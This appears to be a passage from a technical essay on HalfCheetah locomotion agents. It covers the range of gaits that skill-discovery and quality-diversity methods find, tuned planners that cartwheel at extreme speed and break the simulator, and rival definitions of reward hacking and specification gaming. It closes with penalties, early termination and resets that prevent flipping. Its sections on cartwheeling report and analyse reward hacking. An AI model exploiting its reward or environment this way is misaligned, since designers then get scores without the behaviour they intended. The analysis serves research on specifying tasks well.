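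The paired design could test this on HalfCheetah if the runs separated later. A researcher could save an agent after 50 episodes, continue its training twice with different random numbers, and record whether both copies end in the same posture. If 30% of agents ended up on their backs, two unrelated agents would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). With ten pairs, at least nine would have to match to make chance an unlikely explanation, since unrelated agents would match that often only about 4% of the time. Repeating the test with copies saved after 10, 100 and 500 episodes would show roughly when an agent's gait becomes hard to change.

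## The range of gaits found on the same body

The seed and early-training experiments show what agents learned when trained to run. Other researchers use methods designed to collect many different ways of moving. Their results show which gaits HalfCheetah's body and simulator allow, including some that ordinary training may rarely reach.

### Rewarding distinguishable behaviour

*Skill discovery* trains a single policy to move in many different ways without any reward for a task. The policy receives an extra input, the skill number, which stays fixed for a whole episode. A second network, the decoder, tries to work out the number from the movement alone. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, describe a general procedure:

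1. Draw a skill number at random, for example from 1 to 64.
2. Run the policy for one episode with that number.
3. Give the decoder a record of the movement. It assigns a probability to each of the 64 numbers.
4. Reward the policy with the logarithm of the probability given to the correct number.
5. Train the decoder on the same episodes and repeat.

An untrained decoder gives the correct number a probability of about 1/64, so the reward starts near −4.16. It reaches its maximum of 0 when the decoder is always certain and correct, which requires 64 distinguishable movements. Training determines which movement goes with which number.

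The results depend on what the decoder receives. Achiam and colleagues compared three methods. One gives the decoder only the last state of the episode, DIAYN gives it every state separately, and their own method, VALOR, gives it the changes between 11 evenly spaced moments. Under VALOR, standing still in different poses earns no extra reward because all the changes are zero. DIAYN more often produced skills that settled into a fixed pose. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) also reports that earlier methods tended to learn static poses. Its own method produced rolling and somersaults, but on a walker and a four-legged robot.

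On HalfCheetah, all three methods in the 2018 comparison found gaits that varied in speed and direction. Each method produced 192 behaviours, 64 for each of three seeds. Achiam and colleagues scored the behaviours by the robot's horizontal position after 1,000 steps, which, like the return, does not measure posture.

There are also fewer gaits than skills, because a decoder can learn to tell skills apart by very small differences. Achiam and colleagues taught a simple point-shaped agent hundreds of skills, but warned that the method might only be dividing the same behaviours more finely.

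### Random rewards and two directions of travel

As a comparison, Achiam and colleagues replaced the decoder with random reward functions. For each skill number, they drew a random list of weights, one for each number in the robot's state, and rewarded the agent with the weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Much of the apparent variety in the HalfCheetah results came from combining seeds. Within each seed, the results were "nearly bimodal", with some skills running forward at one speed and the others running backward at another.

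The reward formula may explain the two groups. Joint angles have limits, and joint velocities largely cancel as a leg swings back and forth, but forward velocity can stay high for the whole episode. Its random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half the reward functions would favour travel in each direction.

Pitch also has a random weight. If the state contained the raw pitch angle, which does not reset after a full turn, an agent could keep increasing its reward by somersaulting in one direction, and rolling would also carry it along the track. Achiam and colleagues describe the two modes as running, but the final position would not distinguish running from rolling. The result is good evidence of two directions of travel within a seed, but weak evidence about upright and inverted gaits.

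### Flips

Taehwan Kwon's *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* reports forward flips and single backflips on HalfCheetah-v3, as well as the triple backflips mentioned earlier. The method treats each whole trajectory as a separate skill and rewards the agent for being able to reach many different final states. The number of skills has no preset limit, and Kwon reports that new behaviours kept appearing as training continued.

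The raw pitch angle may explain why this method produced so many flips. A robot that lands on its feet after three backflips has a pitch near −18.8, while one that never turned over has a pitch near 0, so the two count as different final states. The standard observation leaves out horizontal position, so if Kwon used it, an extra somersault would count as a different final state but travelling ten metres further would not.

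Kwon restricted each motor to five torque levels. Some of the short trajectories ended before the outcome of a flip was clear, and the figure marks these with a question mark. The flips show that the motors are strong enough to turn the body over repeatedly from a standing start, but not that the robot can travel on its back. Kwon gives no speeds or frequencies.

A different definition of a good skill might discourage flips. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, reward a skill when its next state is likely under that skill and unlikely under the others:

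reward = log (probability of the next state under this skill / average probability under randomly drawn skills)

A movement with an unpredictable outcome has a low probability in the numerator of this reward, so it earns little even if no other skill resembles it. If a flip's landing is hard to predict, the reward would discourage flipping, whereas Kwon's method favours any new final state. The two methods could therefore find very different sets of movements on the same body.

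### Crawling, hopping and galloping backward

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) search for reward functions instead of directly for movements. One language model, the Planner, suggests a new kind of behaviour, and another, the Mutator, writes a reward for it in code. A new policy then trains on that reward with PPO for 100,000 steps, the equivalent of 100 full episodes.

Habitats tests every policy in the population on every reward. A policy survives only if it beats random actions and no other policy beats it on its own reward. This removes rewards that are too hard to learn and policies that another policy has made redundant.

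The researchers used the cheetah from the DeepMind Control Suite and describe three of its learned behaviours:

- A crawl, in which the robot drags itself forward on its belly. The reward paid for forward speed and penalised a raised or tilted torso.
- Repeated vertical hops, with almost no horizontal movement. The reward paid for upward speed and height, and penalised sideways drift and tilting.
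- A coordinated gallop in the backward direction.

The crawl shows that an agent with this kind of body can learn the "belly-slide exploit" in Lonelyguyse1's training guard. But this agent was rewarded for keeping its torso low, so the crawl does not show that an agent rewarded only for speed would move this way.

Bolouri and colleagues stress that nobody specified the crawl or the hops, but their prompt gave the language models example objectives for the cheetah, including running backward, holding a chosen torso height or posture, and performing flips. The backward gallop came directly from that list and the crawl is close to an item on it, so the vertical hops are the most original of the three gaits.

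Over three seeds, the final cheetah populations contained an average of seven distinct policies that clearly beat random actions. Two simpler versions of the method, both without the Planner, averaged four each. These counts distinguish policies by their scores on the population's own rewards, so they do not measure how many gaits would look different to a viewer.

The rewards for crawling and hopping both penalised tilting, and a robot on its back is tilted by 180 degrees. The lack of an inverted gait in those results is therefore not evidence that the body cannot produce one.

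### Keeping the best policy of each kind

*Quality-diversity* methods collect policies that perform well and differ from one another. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, sorts policies into a grid by a few measurements of their behaviour, called *descriptors*. Each cell holds the highest-scoring policy found so far with that combination of values. The algorithm picks stored policies, changes them, tests the results, and keeps each new policy if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one.

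For legged robots, the usual descriptor is the *duty factor*, the share of time that a foot touches the ground:

duty factor of a foot = number of steps in which it touches the ground / total number of steps

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) used this measure for a six-legged robot, with one value per leg. It also tried alternatives, such as the energy used by each leg. HalfCheetah has only two feet, so its grid has two dimensions. *Time to Play* (2025) sorts gaits on the Brax version of HalfCheetah by duty factor alone. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) uses the same front-foot and back-foot measure for what appears to be its HalfCheetah task. It also has separate rewards for walking and running in each direction. The walking rewards stop increasing at 2 metres per second and the running rewards at 5.

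Foot contact is a poor way to find inverted gaits. A robot on its back with its legs in the air has a duty factor of zero for both feet, and so does one that slides on its belly with its feet raised. Both fall in the same grid cell, which keeps only the higher-scoring one. A grid can therefore contain an inverted gait that its foot-contact values don't identify, or discard one in favor of a faster belly slide. The Brax cheetah that pushes off its back knee could also record little foot contact while using its leg vigorously.

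Pitch is more informative, but how much it reveals depends on how researchers measure it. *Robustness for Free* (2023) sorts the gaits of simulated soft robots partly by "wobble", how much the body tips back and forth. A HalfCheetah lying steadily on its back would have as little wobble as one running steadily on its feet. The paper also scores absolute horizontal speed, treating the choice of front and back as arbitrary, whereas the standard HalfCheetah reward depends on the direction of travel.

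None of the HalfCheetah results described here compares the speed of an inverted gait with that of upright running. Achiam and colleagues measured distance but did not record posture, and Kwon reported posture but gave no speeds. A quality-diversity search could provide the comparison if its grid had a third dimension for the share of time spent upside down. The robot would then be known to travel on its back at least as fast as the best policy in the inverted cells.

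### A way to label runs by gait

Researchers can use the same descriptors to label ordinary training runs. For each test episode, they would record the horizontal position, the pitch angle and whether each foot touches the ground. Foot contacts have to come from the simulator because the 17 standard observations do not include them.

The posture label uses the cosine of the pitch angle. A step counts as upright if the cosine is above 0.5, which means within 60 degrees of upright, and as inverted if it is below −0.5. Counting steps is safer than averaging the cosine, since an agent that spends half its time in each posture would average about zero, and so would one that balances on its nose throughout. The following rules apply in order:

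| Posture label | Rule | Reported behaviour it would probably cover |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbling | At least 10 net turns in 50 seconds | Continuous rolling |
| Upright | At least 80% of steps upright | Running, crawling, vertical hopping |
| Inverted | At least 80% of steps inverted | The gait in Irpan's video |
| On end | At least 80% of steps in between | Walking on the head |
| Mixed | Anything else | Running, then falling and sliding |

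The researcher then adds the mean velocity, which is the net distance divided by 50 seconds. The label is "forward" above 0.6 metres per second, because the forward reward then exceeds the highest possible control cost. It is "backward" below −0.6 and "in place" in between.

Finally, the duty factors separate gaits that share a posture and a direction. A foot that drags constantly has a duty factor near 1, and one that never touches the ground has a duty factor near 0. A running robot repeatedly lifts and plants both feet, so both values should lie well between these extremes. These cut-offs are arbitrary, and a researcher should check them against a few videos before trusting them.

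The upright SAC policy released by Lonelyguyse1 is a simple example. In its test episode, the torso never tilted more than 0.269 radians (a cosine of at least 0.96), so every step was upright and the robot made no full turns. Its mean speed was 7.465 metres per second. Its label is "upright, forward, 7.5 m/s". The model page does not list foot contacts, so that part of the label is blank.

When an agent changes gait partway through an episode, each part of the episode needs its own label. Suppose an agent runs upright at 5 metres per second for 20 seconds, then flips and slides on its back at 2 metres per second for the remaining 30. It is inverted for 60% of the episode, and its mean speed of 3.2 metres per second matches neither gait. Labelling each five-second stretch separately, with one full turn as the limit for tumbling, would give four upright stretches followed by six inverted ones,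 and would show when the robot flipped.

### Possible gaits and likely gaits

A directed search can show that a gait is possible, but ordinary training has a different objective. Kwon's method rewarded new final states, so a triple backflip on the spot could earn reward. Under the standard HalfCheetah reward, the same movement would earn nothing for distance and lose points for torque.

A gait can also be common in ordinary training without being the best the body can do. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) compared the two algorithms on a simulated six-legged robot. In one set of experiments, PPO "quite often" produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked upside down, which the paper describes as a local optimum. The median distance was 1.5 metres with PPO and 3 metres with MAP-Elites. The PPO figure includes runs with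 other gaits, so the difference does not mean that walking upside down is half as fast.

The paper attributes the upside-down walk partly to the shape of the robot, whose lower legs extend above its knee joints. How often the walk appears on that robot is therefore a poor guide to how often it would appear on HalfCheetah. The many gaits that Mania and colleagues saw across 100 Humanoid seeds are also a poor guide to HalfCheetah, because Humanoid has a different body too.

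Labelling every run trained on the standard reward would give an estimate of how likely an inverted gait is. If 6 of 30 runs were inverted, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 8% to 39%. If none of the 30 were, the true rate could still be almost 10%, and if none of 100 were, it could still be about 3%. The estimate would apply only to the algorithm, settings and simulator used.

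## Tumbling gaits that outscore running, and what counts as reward hacking

Irpan treats his agent's gait as a mistake, since running on its feet would have been better. Other HalfCheetah agents have tumbled repeatedly and earned several times as much reward as agents that run. Researchers disagree about which of these behaviours count as reward hacking, partly because they define the term differently.

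The highest scores come from Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They automated the choice of *hyperparameters*, the settings, such as the size of each update, that researchers normally pick by hand before training.

### Planning with a learned model

They tuned a method called PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". Kurtland Chua, one of Zhang's co-authors, had introduced it with other colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). PETS is *model-based*, which means that the agent learns to predict how the robot will move and uses the predictions to plan. With the hand-tuned settings, it works like this on HalfCheetah:

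1. The robot takes random actions for one episode, and the program records what happens.
2. Several neural networks learn from the record to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each predicts a range of likely outcomes, and the networks tend to disagree where they have little data.
3. At every step, the planner draws 500 random sequences of 30 actions and uses the networks to predict the reward from each.
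4. It keeps the best tenth, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this for five rounds.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again from the new state.
6. After each episode, the networks train on all the data so far. Training lasts for 300 episodes.

Thirty actions cover 1.5 seconds. The search in steps 3 and 4 is the cross-entropy method (CEM). In one test, Chua and colleagues replaced the learned networks with MuJoCo itself, which made the predictions perfect. CEM scored significantly higher on HalfCheetah than a planner that only tried random sequences. A better search can therefore raise the score even if the predictions don't improve.

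Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings for the networks and the settings for CEM in separate experiments. They compared four ways of choosing them:

- Random search trains 40 agents, each with randomly chosen settings.
- Hyperband also draws settings at random, but stops the weaker agents early and spends the saved time on the stronger ones.
- Population-based training (PBT) trains many agents side by side. Every five episodes, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, then usually changes the copies' settings slightly.
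- PBT with backtracking can also replace a poor agent with a good one saved earlier in training.

### Cartwheels at 50 metres per second

Some of the tuned agents learned what Zhang and colleagues call a "rolling gait", in which the robot cartwheels continually. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, an article on the website AIhub, that an agent can turn a stumble or a flip into a cartwheel. Chaining cartwheels together gives it much more speed than running. The article opens with animations of the robot running and cartwheeling, so the evidence for the gait includes video as well as scores.

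When PBT tuned the network settings, the five best agents averaged a return of around 50,000. In the CEM experiment, most agents from random search and PBT with backtracking finished near 10,000, and Zhang and colleagues describe the backtracking agents as fast runners. Under the standard reward, 10,000 points correspond to a mean speed of a little over 10 metres per second. A return of 50,000 means the robot covered at least 2,500 metres in 50 seconds, a mean speed of at least 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour.

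At that speed, the body travels 2.5 metres between actions and half a metre in each simulator timestep. MuJoCo may not calculate contacts with the ground accurately when the body moves that far in one timestep, so some of the speed could come from numerical error. Repeating the gait with a shorter timestep would test this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so.

In some runs, the simulation eventually failed with an overflow error, which occurs when a number becomes too large for the computer to store. Lambert and colleagues give an example warning of an unstable acceleration at 40.42 seconds in "DOF 0", the robot's horizontal movement. If the clock restarted with each episode, the robot was about four-fifths of the way through the episode.

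Zhang and colleagues write in the text that some runs were so fast that the simulator broke, and in a figure caption that the algorithm discovered a bug that lets forward speed rise to infinity. Both can be true if cartwheeling produces the speed and the bug appears only once the robot is moving extremely fast. Either way, the gait and the overflow are separate, since a robot can cartwheel without crashing the simulator.

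### How often the agents cartwheeled

Zhang and colleagues do not say how many agents cartwheeled. They write that "some" tuned agents learned the gait and that "a few" explain PBT's high scores in the CEM experiment. They also stopped plotting a learning curve once a third of the population had hit the overflow error, which would be about 13 agents if the population had 40 members.

Those agents did not all discover the gait independently. PBT copies a successful agent's networks, settings and recorded data, so one cartwheeling agent can soon become several. When Zhang and colleagues stopped copying the recorded data, the performance of the five best agents fell by 75% in the network experiment and by 25% in the CEM experiment.

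They also took the best settings from each search and trained new agents with five seeds. On HalfCheetah, these agents' returns were about ten times those of agents with hand-tuned settings. Faster running is unlikely to explain so large a gain, so at least some of the new agents probably cartwheeled too.

Backtracking prevented the tumbling gait in the CEM experiment. An agent that stumbles or falls earns less at first, so PBT with backtracking replaced it with a better runner before it could learn to roll. The whole population learned to run quickly, but no agent learned to cartwheel. Running was a local optimum for these agents because they had to earn less reward before they could earn more. In Irpan's account, by contrast, falling led the agent away from a better gait.

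In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 40 agents that differed only in how many steps they planned ahead. Agents with short plans did well in the first ten episodes but never learned the gaits with higher returns. The shortest plan allowed, five steps, covers a quarter of a second, so it may include the speed lost in a fall but not the speed the robot could gain afterwards.

However, falling alone was not enough to produce a cartwheel, and the worst agents in that experiment just kept falling. Their networks predicted these falls well, even better than the best agents' networks predicted their own movements, but did badly on episodes from more successful agents. Like an agent that has only ever slid on its back, the worst agents had little data from which to learn anything else.

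The gait does not seem to be unique to PETS. Pinneri and colleagues, who also used version 3 of HalfCheetah, regarded rolling as a common result of strong optimisation. In their main experiments, they planned with MuJoCo itself, so the planner had no learned model whose errors it could exploit. They don't give a return for the rolling gait because they changed the reward to prevent it.

### Lambert's accounts and the DeepMind list

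Nathan Lambert, one of Zhang's co-authors, posted the cartwheeling video on Twitter, where it spread widely. It was then added to a list of surprising AI behaviours kept by researchers at DeepMind. A copy of that list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, calls the case "Half Cheetah spinning" and credits Lambert. According to the entry, the algorithm exploited the reward for forward velocity, which led to an overflow error and "visual hilarity".

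In another entry on the list, from 1994, simulated creatures bred for speed grew very tall and moved fast by falling over, which requires no fault in the simulator. In one from 1998, a program for landing aircraft earned a perfect score by creating forces so large that an overflow made the simulator treat them as zero. The cheetah's overflow instead stopped the simulation, after the robot had earned an extreme return.

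The copy credits Irpan's blog post for two examples, a robot arm that flips a Lego block and a circuit that depends on a disconnected logic gate, but does not include his HalfCheetah agent. The list is for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions, so this omission is consistent with Irpan's own view of the agent.

Lambert has returned to the case in his newsletter, Interconnects. In *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, he uses it as an example of *exploitation*, which he defines as a solution with unintended behaviour. In *OpenAI's o3*, a 2025 post about a language model, he called it *over-optimization*, meaning that the optimiser is stronger than the environment or reward function it learns from and finds flaws in them.

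In that post, Lambert attributes over-optimization in simulated robots to brittle environments and unrealistic tasks, and in language models trained on human feedback to poor reward functions. By this account, the cheetah's cartwheels result mainly from flaws in the simulated task. The AIhub article also presents them as a kind of success. Lambert and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms can score much higher than researchers had thought and that the field needs new benchmarks.

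### Two definitions

Irpan says reward hacking implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. He calls it "the exception" and says that agents much more often end in a poor local optimum, as he thinks the agent on its back did. By his definition, an agent that earns less reward than one that runs is not reward hacking.

In the DeepMind blog post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term more broadly, without such a comparison, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute it to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The specification includes the training environment as well as the reward, so exploiting a simulator bug also counts.

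This definition can support the view that both HalfCheetah agents are specification failures. The designer wanted a robot that runs, but the reward formula ignores posture and a fall never ends the episode. On this view, the designer is responsible for any unintended behaviour that earns reward under these rules. The view has a practical advantage, since a designer can change the reward or the rules without waiting for better algorithms.

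A reward function permits every behaviour, including standing still and running backward, which it discourages only by giving them less reward. If sliding on the back also earns less than running, the reward function already ranks the two gaits as the designer would, and the algorithm has failed to find the better one. A slow slide is also a poor fit for Krakovna and colleagues' description of a shortcut that earns "lots of reward".

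Their definition also depends on what the designer intended. Irpan says the goal of HalfCheetah is to learn a running gait, so a cartwheel doesn't meet it. Someone who only wanted a body that covers ground quickly would consider the cartwheel a good solution. Krakovna and colleagues accept that desirable and undesirable surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate them.

They also point out that gaming is a good sign when the purpose is to test a learning algorithm, since the agent has found a new way to achieve the stated objective. HalfCheetah is mostly used for such tests. Even in these tests, an unnoticed cartwheeling agent can inflate the average return and make a comparison misleading.

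### A test that compares returns

Researchers can settle part of this dispute without knowing what the designer intended. They can compare the odd gait's return with the best known return of an upright agent, using the same reward, task version and episode length.

- If the odd gait's return is lower, the agent has missed a better policy, and better exploration should make the gait rarer.
- If it is higher, the reward gives agents a reason to prefer the odd gait, and better optimisation should make the gait more common. Removing that reason requires a change to the reward or the task.

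Both returns are only the best results so far. A later agent might run faster, or might improve the odd gait until it overtakes running. A low return shows only that a particular agent fell short, and another agent with the same gait might do better. A low discount factor can also complicate the first case, because it can make staying down the better choice.

The cartwheeling agents are in the second group. Zhang and colleagues report scores of about 50,000 for the best of them and about 10,000 for running, on the same version of the task. A runner would have to reach 50 metres per second to match the best cartwheeler. Cartwheeling is reward hacking by Irpan's definition, and it is specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues' definition if the designer wanted the robot to run.

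The evidence also fits the prediction about optimisation. Automatic tuning raised returns tenfold over hand-tuned settings, and Pinneri and colleagues associate rolling with strong optimisers. But PBT with backtracking, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a greedier version of PBT, prevented cartwheels by discarding agents that fell. Exploration can therefore help an agent discover a reward hack as well as escape a poor gait.

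Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimiser that extracts all the reward it can from an environment. The cartwheeling agents fit this description, but an agent that slides slowly on its back does not, because it misses most of the available reward.

Irpan's agent cannot be classified with certainty, because he reports only that it earned some positive reward. It would have had to move on its back at 7.0 to 7.6 metres per second to match the upright policy released by Lonelyguyse1, and at 10 or more to match Zhang and colleagues' runners. This assumes that Irpan used the standard reward. *GEP-PG*, which appeared in the same month as his post, gives the same reward formula and 1,000-step episodes, so the standard task of that time was similar enough for a rough comparison.

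| Agent | Return of the odd gait | Upright return | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, cartwheeling | About 50,000 | About 10,000, same version | Higher: reward hacking |
| Weights & Biases, walking on its head | About 1,700 | 7,032, later version | Lower: poor local optimum |
| Irpan, moving on its back | Not reported | 7,032 or about 10,000, version uncertain | Open, probably lower |

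The evidence that moving on the back probably scores lower than running is indirect. Irpan, who knew the task, considered running better. The DDPG agents of Plappert and colleagues stopped wiggling on their backs when they explored with parameter noise, as the test predicts for a low-scoring gait, but Plappert and colleagues do not give a separate return for the wiggling agents either.

Even if Irpan's agent scored poorly, better exploration would not necessarily have taught it to run. Lambert and colleagues describe flips as a possible first step toward cartwheels, which earn far more reward than running. A stronger algorithm might have taken the agent from moving on its back to tumbling, without it learning to run in between.

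## What happens when flipping is penalised, ends the episode or is reversed

A designer who wants an upright HalfCheetah can change the task instead of waiting for better exploration. The changed task can penalise tilting, end the episode when the robot tips over, or put a fallen robot back on its feet. Researchers have tried all three on HalfCheetah, usually to make some other experiment work, so they rarely measured the effect on gaits.

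### Making tilt cost reward

The planner that Guzman and colleagues used tended to turn the robot upside down at speed, so they gave it this reward at each step:

reward = forward speed − 0.01 × (sum of squared torque commands) − inclination

The run also ended when the inclination passed π/2 (90 degrees) in either direction. If the inclination was measured in radians, the penalty is about 0.26 points per step for a 15-degree tilt and 1.57 at the limit. The printed formula has no absolute-value sign, so taken literally it would penalise tilting one way and reward tilting the other, though the code may differ.

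With these changes, the planner could solve the task. With the unmodified reward, all the methods that Guzman and colleagues used to tune the planner performed poorly, possibly because that reward gave it too little information. This is the closest thing to a test of a posture penalty on HalfCheetah, but it compares rewards and does not count flips. The modified reward also penalises torque at only a tenth of the standard weight, so the posture penalty is not the only difference from the standard task.

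A penalty can also grow faster than the tilt. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) leaves posture out of its HalfCheetah reward but adds this term for Hopper, where θ is the tilt of the torso:

1 − (θ / 30°)²

On HalfCheetah, the same term would hardly affect a good runner, because a 15-degree tilt would still earn 0.75 points per step. A robot on its back would lose 35 points per step, far more than it could gain by sliding. But the term would also reward the agent for not moving, because a robot that stood still and level would earn 1,000 points per episode.

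A robot that somersaults and lands on its feet would still have a θ of 360 degrees and lose 143 points per step. A penalty based on the cosine of the pitch avoids this.

### How large the penalty has to be

The earlier example had a robot that earns 2 points per step on its back and 5 running upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose that every inverted step now costs an extra *p* points:

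value of staying down = (2 − p) / (1 − 0.99)

This is zero when *p* is 2, so a penalty of 2 points per inverted step makes staying on the back worthless.

A robot that gets up pays the penalty too, for as long as the recovery lasts. If it needs 50 steps, earns nothing else during them and counts as inverted throughout, then

value of getting up = 0.99⁵⁰ × (value once upright) − p × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99)

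which is about 0.605 × (value once upright) − 39.5p. The result depends on what the robot can do once it is up:

| Penalty per inverted step | Stay down and slide | Get up, then run | Get up, then stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 303 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 263 | −39 |
| 2 | 0 | 224 | −79 |
| 4 | −200 | 145 | −158 |

A penalty of 2 per step lowers the value of a successful recovery by about a quarter, from 303 to 224. Each 50-step recovery reduces the undiscounted return by 100 points, the reward for 5 metres of travel. An agent that flipped and recovered three times per episode during training would lose 300 points per episode.

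Even so, the penalty makes recovery more attractive compared with sliding. The advantage of getting up and running grows from 103 to 224, and the longest recovery that is still better than sliding rises from 91 steps to 124.

An agent that has not yet learned to run benefits much less. With a penalty of 2, getting up and standing still is worth −79, while staying down is worth 0. Getting up is better only if the penalty exceeds 2 / 0.99⁵⁰, or about 3.3 points per step. Failed attempts also lose as much reward relative to sliding as before, because the robot receives the same penalty either way. A penalty that shrinks as the torso turns upright, like the one Guzman and colleagues intended, would give the agent some credit for partial progress.

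A flat penalty of 2 is therefore better at preventing agents from learning to flip and slide than at making them stop once they have learned it. At the start of an episode, any upright gait with a positive net reward now beats flipping and sliding, whereas without the penalty it would have to earn more than about 2 points per step.

### Ending the episode after a flip

In the example, early termination makes the future after a flip worth zero, the same as staying down with a penalty of 2. But a terminated agent cannot get up and collect the 224.

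Termination can also encourage falling early in training. For an untrained robot that twitches at random, continuing has a value of −20 because of the control cost, while ending the episode has a value of 0. A forward topple that earns 10 points would therefore still be attractive, as in Irpan's account. But the robot should unlearn it more easily, because any upright gait that earns more than about 0.1 points per step has a higher value than the fall.

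Some designers add a large penalty to the termination. In *Towards continuous control of flippers for a multi-terrain robot* (2017), a tracked robot learning to climb stairs loses 1,000 points if it turns upside down, and the episode ends. The robot's other rewards differ from HalfCheetah's, but a penalty of that size could stop a HalfCheetah agent from learning to run. An agent that earned 5 points per step but fell before step 200 would score less than one that stood still, and agents fall often early in training.

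A strict rule also makes a good runner more cautious. In the earlier example, speeding up from 5 to 6 points per step was worthwhile if the robot fell less often than once every 297 steps. If a fall ends the episode, the limit becomes once every 495 steps. With an extra penalty of 1,000, it becomes once every 1,495 steps, which is longer than a whole episode.

### Where to set the limit

Researchers disagree about how far a robot can tip before it can't recover, even for the same kind of robot. Ant is a four-legged MuJoCo robot that moves in three dimensions. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) states that an ant that flips over cannot recover. Its program marks the ant as dead if the torso drops below a height of 0.2 or tips past 90 degrees, so a run can count as a failure even if the ant reaches its goal on that step.

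*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) instead loosens Ant's usual rule to give the robot a chance to get up. The episode ends only if the torso has tipped more than 2.7 radians, about 155 degrees, and has been upside down for a full second. The paper runs HalfCheetah without any such rule.

A grace period like this could suit HalfCheetah if the designer wanted to stop only lasting inverted gaits. One second is 20 HalfCheetah steps, which is less than the 50-step recovery in the example, so the designer might have to lengthen the grace period. The rule would not prevent tumbling, because a robot that turned over once per second at a steady rate would spend only about 0.14 seconds of each turn beyond 155 degrees.

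Planners can apply a limit to their predictions instead of to the robot. *GPU-Accelerated Continuous-Time Successive Convexification for Contact-Implicit Legged Locomotion* (Buckner and Elango, 2026) runs the Gymnasium HalfCheetah with a planner that simulates many possible action sequences and discards any in which the torso tips past a critical pitch or drops below a critical height. The height limit rules out slumping, which a pitch limit would miss because a robot on its belly is still level.

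Discarding these sequences prevents many real falls, but only those that the planner can foresee. If the robot has already passed a limit, every sequence may break the rule, and the planner needs some other way to choose. Buckner and Elango do not give the two limits or test the planner without them, so the effect of the discard rule is unknown. They report that following a trajectory from their own optimisation method scored 6.64% better on the standard objective than the planner alone, over 3.2 seconds of movement, but that comparison measures the effect of their optimiser.

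| Source | Robot | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman and colleagues | HalfCheetah | 90° either way | The run stops; smaller tilts cost reward |
| *When to Ask for Help* | HalfCheetah | 120° | The state gets the lowest possible value, and the agent can ask for a reset |
| Buckner and Elango | HalfCheetah | Pitch and height, values not given | The planner discards the predicted movement |
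| *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* | Ant | 90°, or height below 0.2 | The program marks the ant as dead |
| *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* | Ant | 155°, upside down for 1 second | The episode ends |

### Letting the agent ask for help

In *When to Ask for Help*, by Annie Xie and colleagues, HalfCheetah has to run at a target speed between 3 and 8, which changes every 500 steps. The robot is reset to an upright pose only when the agent requests it, so an agent that never made a request could stay on its back indefinitely.

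Their method, PAINT, works like this:

1. A small neural network, the classifier, estimates whether the robot's current state is reversible, meaning that the robot can still recover from it.
2. When the estimate drops below 0.5, the agent takes 500 random actions and then asks for a reset.
3. At the reset, a supervisor finds the first irreversible state since the last one. The supervisor checks the middle of the record, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on.
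4. The classifier learns from these labels, and the agent learns to avoid the states that the supervisor labelled irreversible.

For the last step, PAINT gives every irreversible state a fixed value:

value of an irreversible state = (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

R_min is the lowest reward in the task, and ε is an optional extra penalty. On HalfCheetah, the rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0, so a flipped robot has a value of zero. This has the same effect as the penalty of 2 in the worked example, but the designer does not need to know how much the robot could earn by sliding. Xie and colleagues prove that, in a task without randomness, any positive ε makes every action that leads to an irreversible state worse than every action that does not. With ε at 0, they prove only that such an action is no better.

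PAINT reached its final performance on HalfCheetah after about 750 resets. This was on par with a comparison method that received a correct label at every step and an immediate reset after every flip. An ordinary SAC agent, reset every 2,000 steps whether or not it had fallen, improved much less per reset.

PAINT needed 8,748 labels on average over five seeds, while the comparison method needed 3 million, one for each step. The standard error of PAINT's average was 3,762, which implies a standard deviation of about 8,400, almost as large as the average. Some seeds must have needed far more labels than others, probably because those agents requested help more often. If so, the seed had a large effect on how often the robot fell, or on how often the classifier wrongly detected a fall.

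These figures may not carry over to the standard task, which has weaker motors and rewards running as fast as possible instead of matching a target speed. The printed reward formula seems to contain an error. It omits the target speed and gives the highest reward for standing still, so its velocity term probably means the gap between the actual speed and the target.

Xie and colleagues could also have tested their assumption that a robot tipped past 120 degrees cannot get up. Their agents took 500 random actions before each of about 750 resets, which would make around 375,000 random steps, mostly starting from a fallen position if the classifier was right. Counting how often the robot ended up on its feet would have measured how likely it is to recover by chance, at least with the stronger motors, but they do not report such a count.

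### Starting from other poses

If the robot is reset when it flips, it doesn't have to get up. Starting episodes in varied poses lets it practise getting up. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the starts of Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but not HalfCheetah.

Their walker and hopper received this reward:

reward = forward speed − 3 × (torso height − desired height)² − 0.1 × (sum of squared torque commands)

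The height term is fairly mild. It subtracts 0.75 points per step when the torso is half a metre too low. If an inverted gait earned 2 points per step, the torso would have to be about 0.82 metres too low for the penalty to cancel that out, and HalfCheetah's torso probably can't drop that far.

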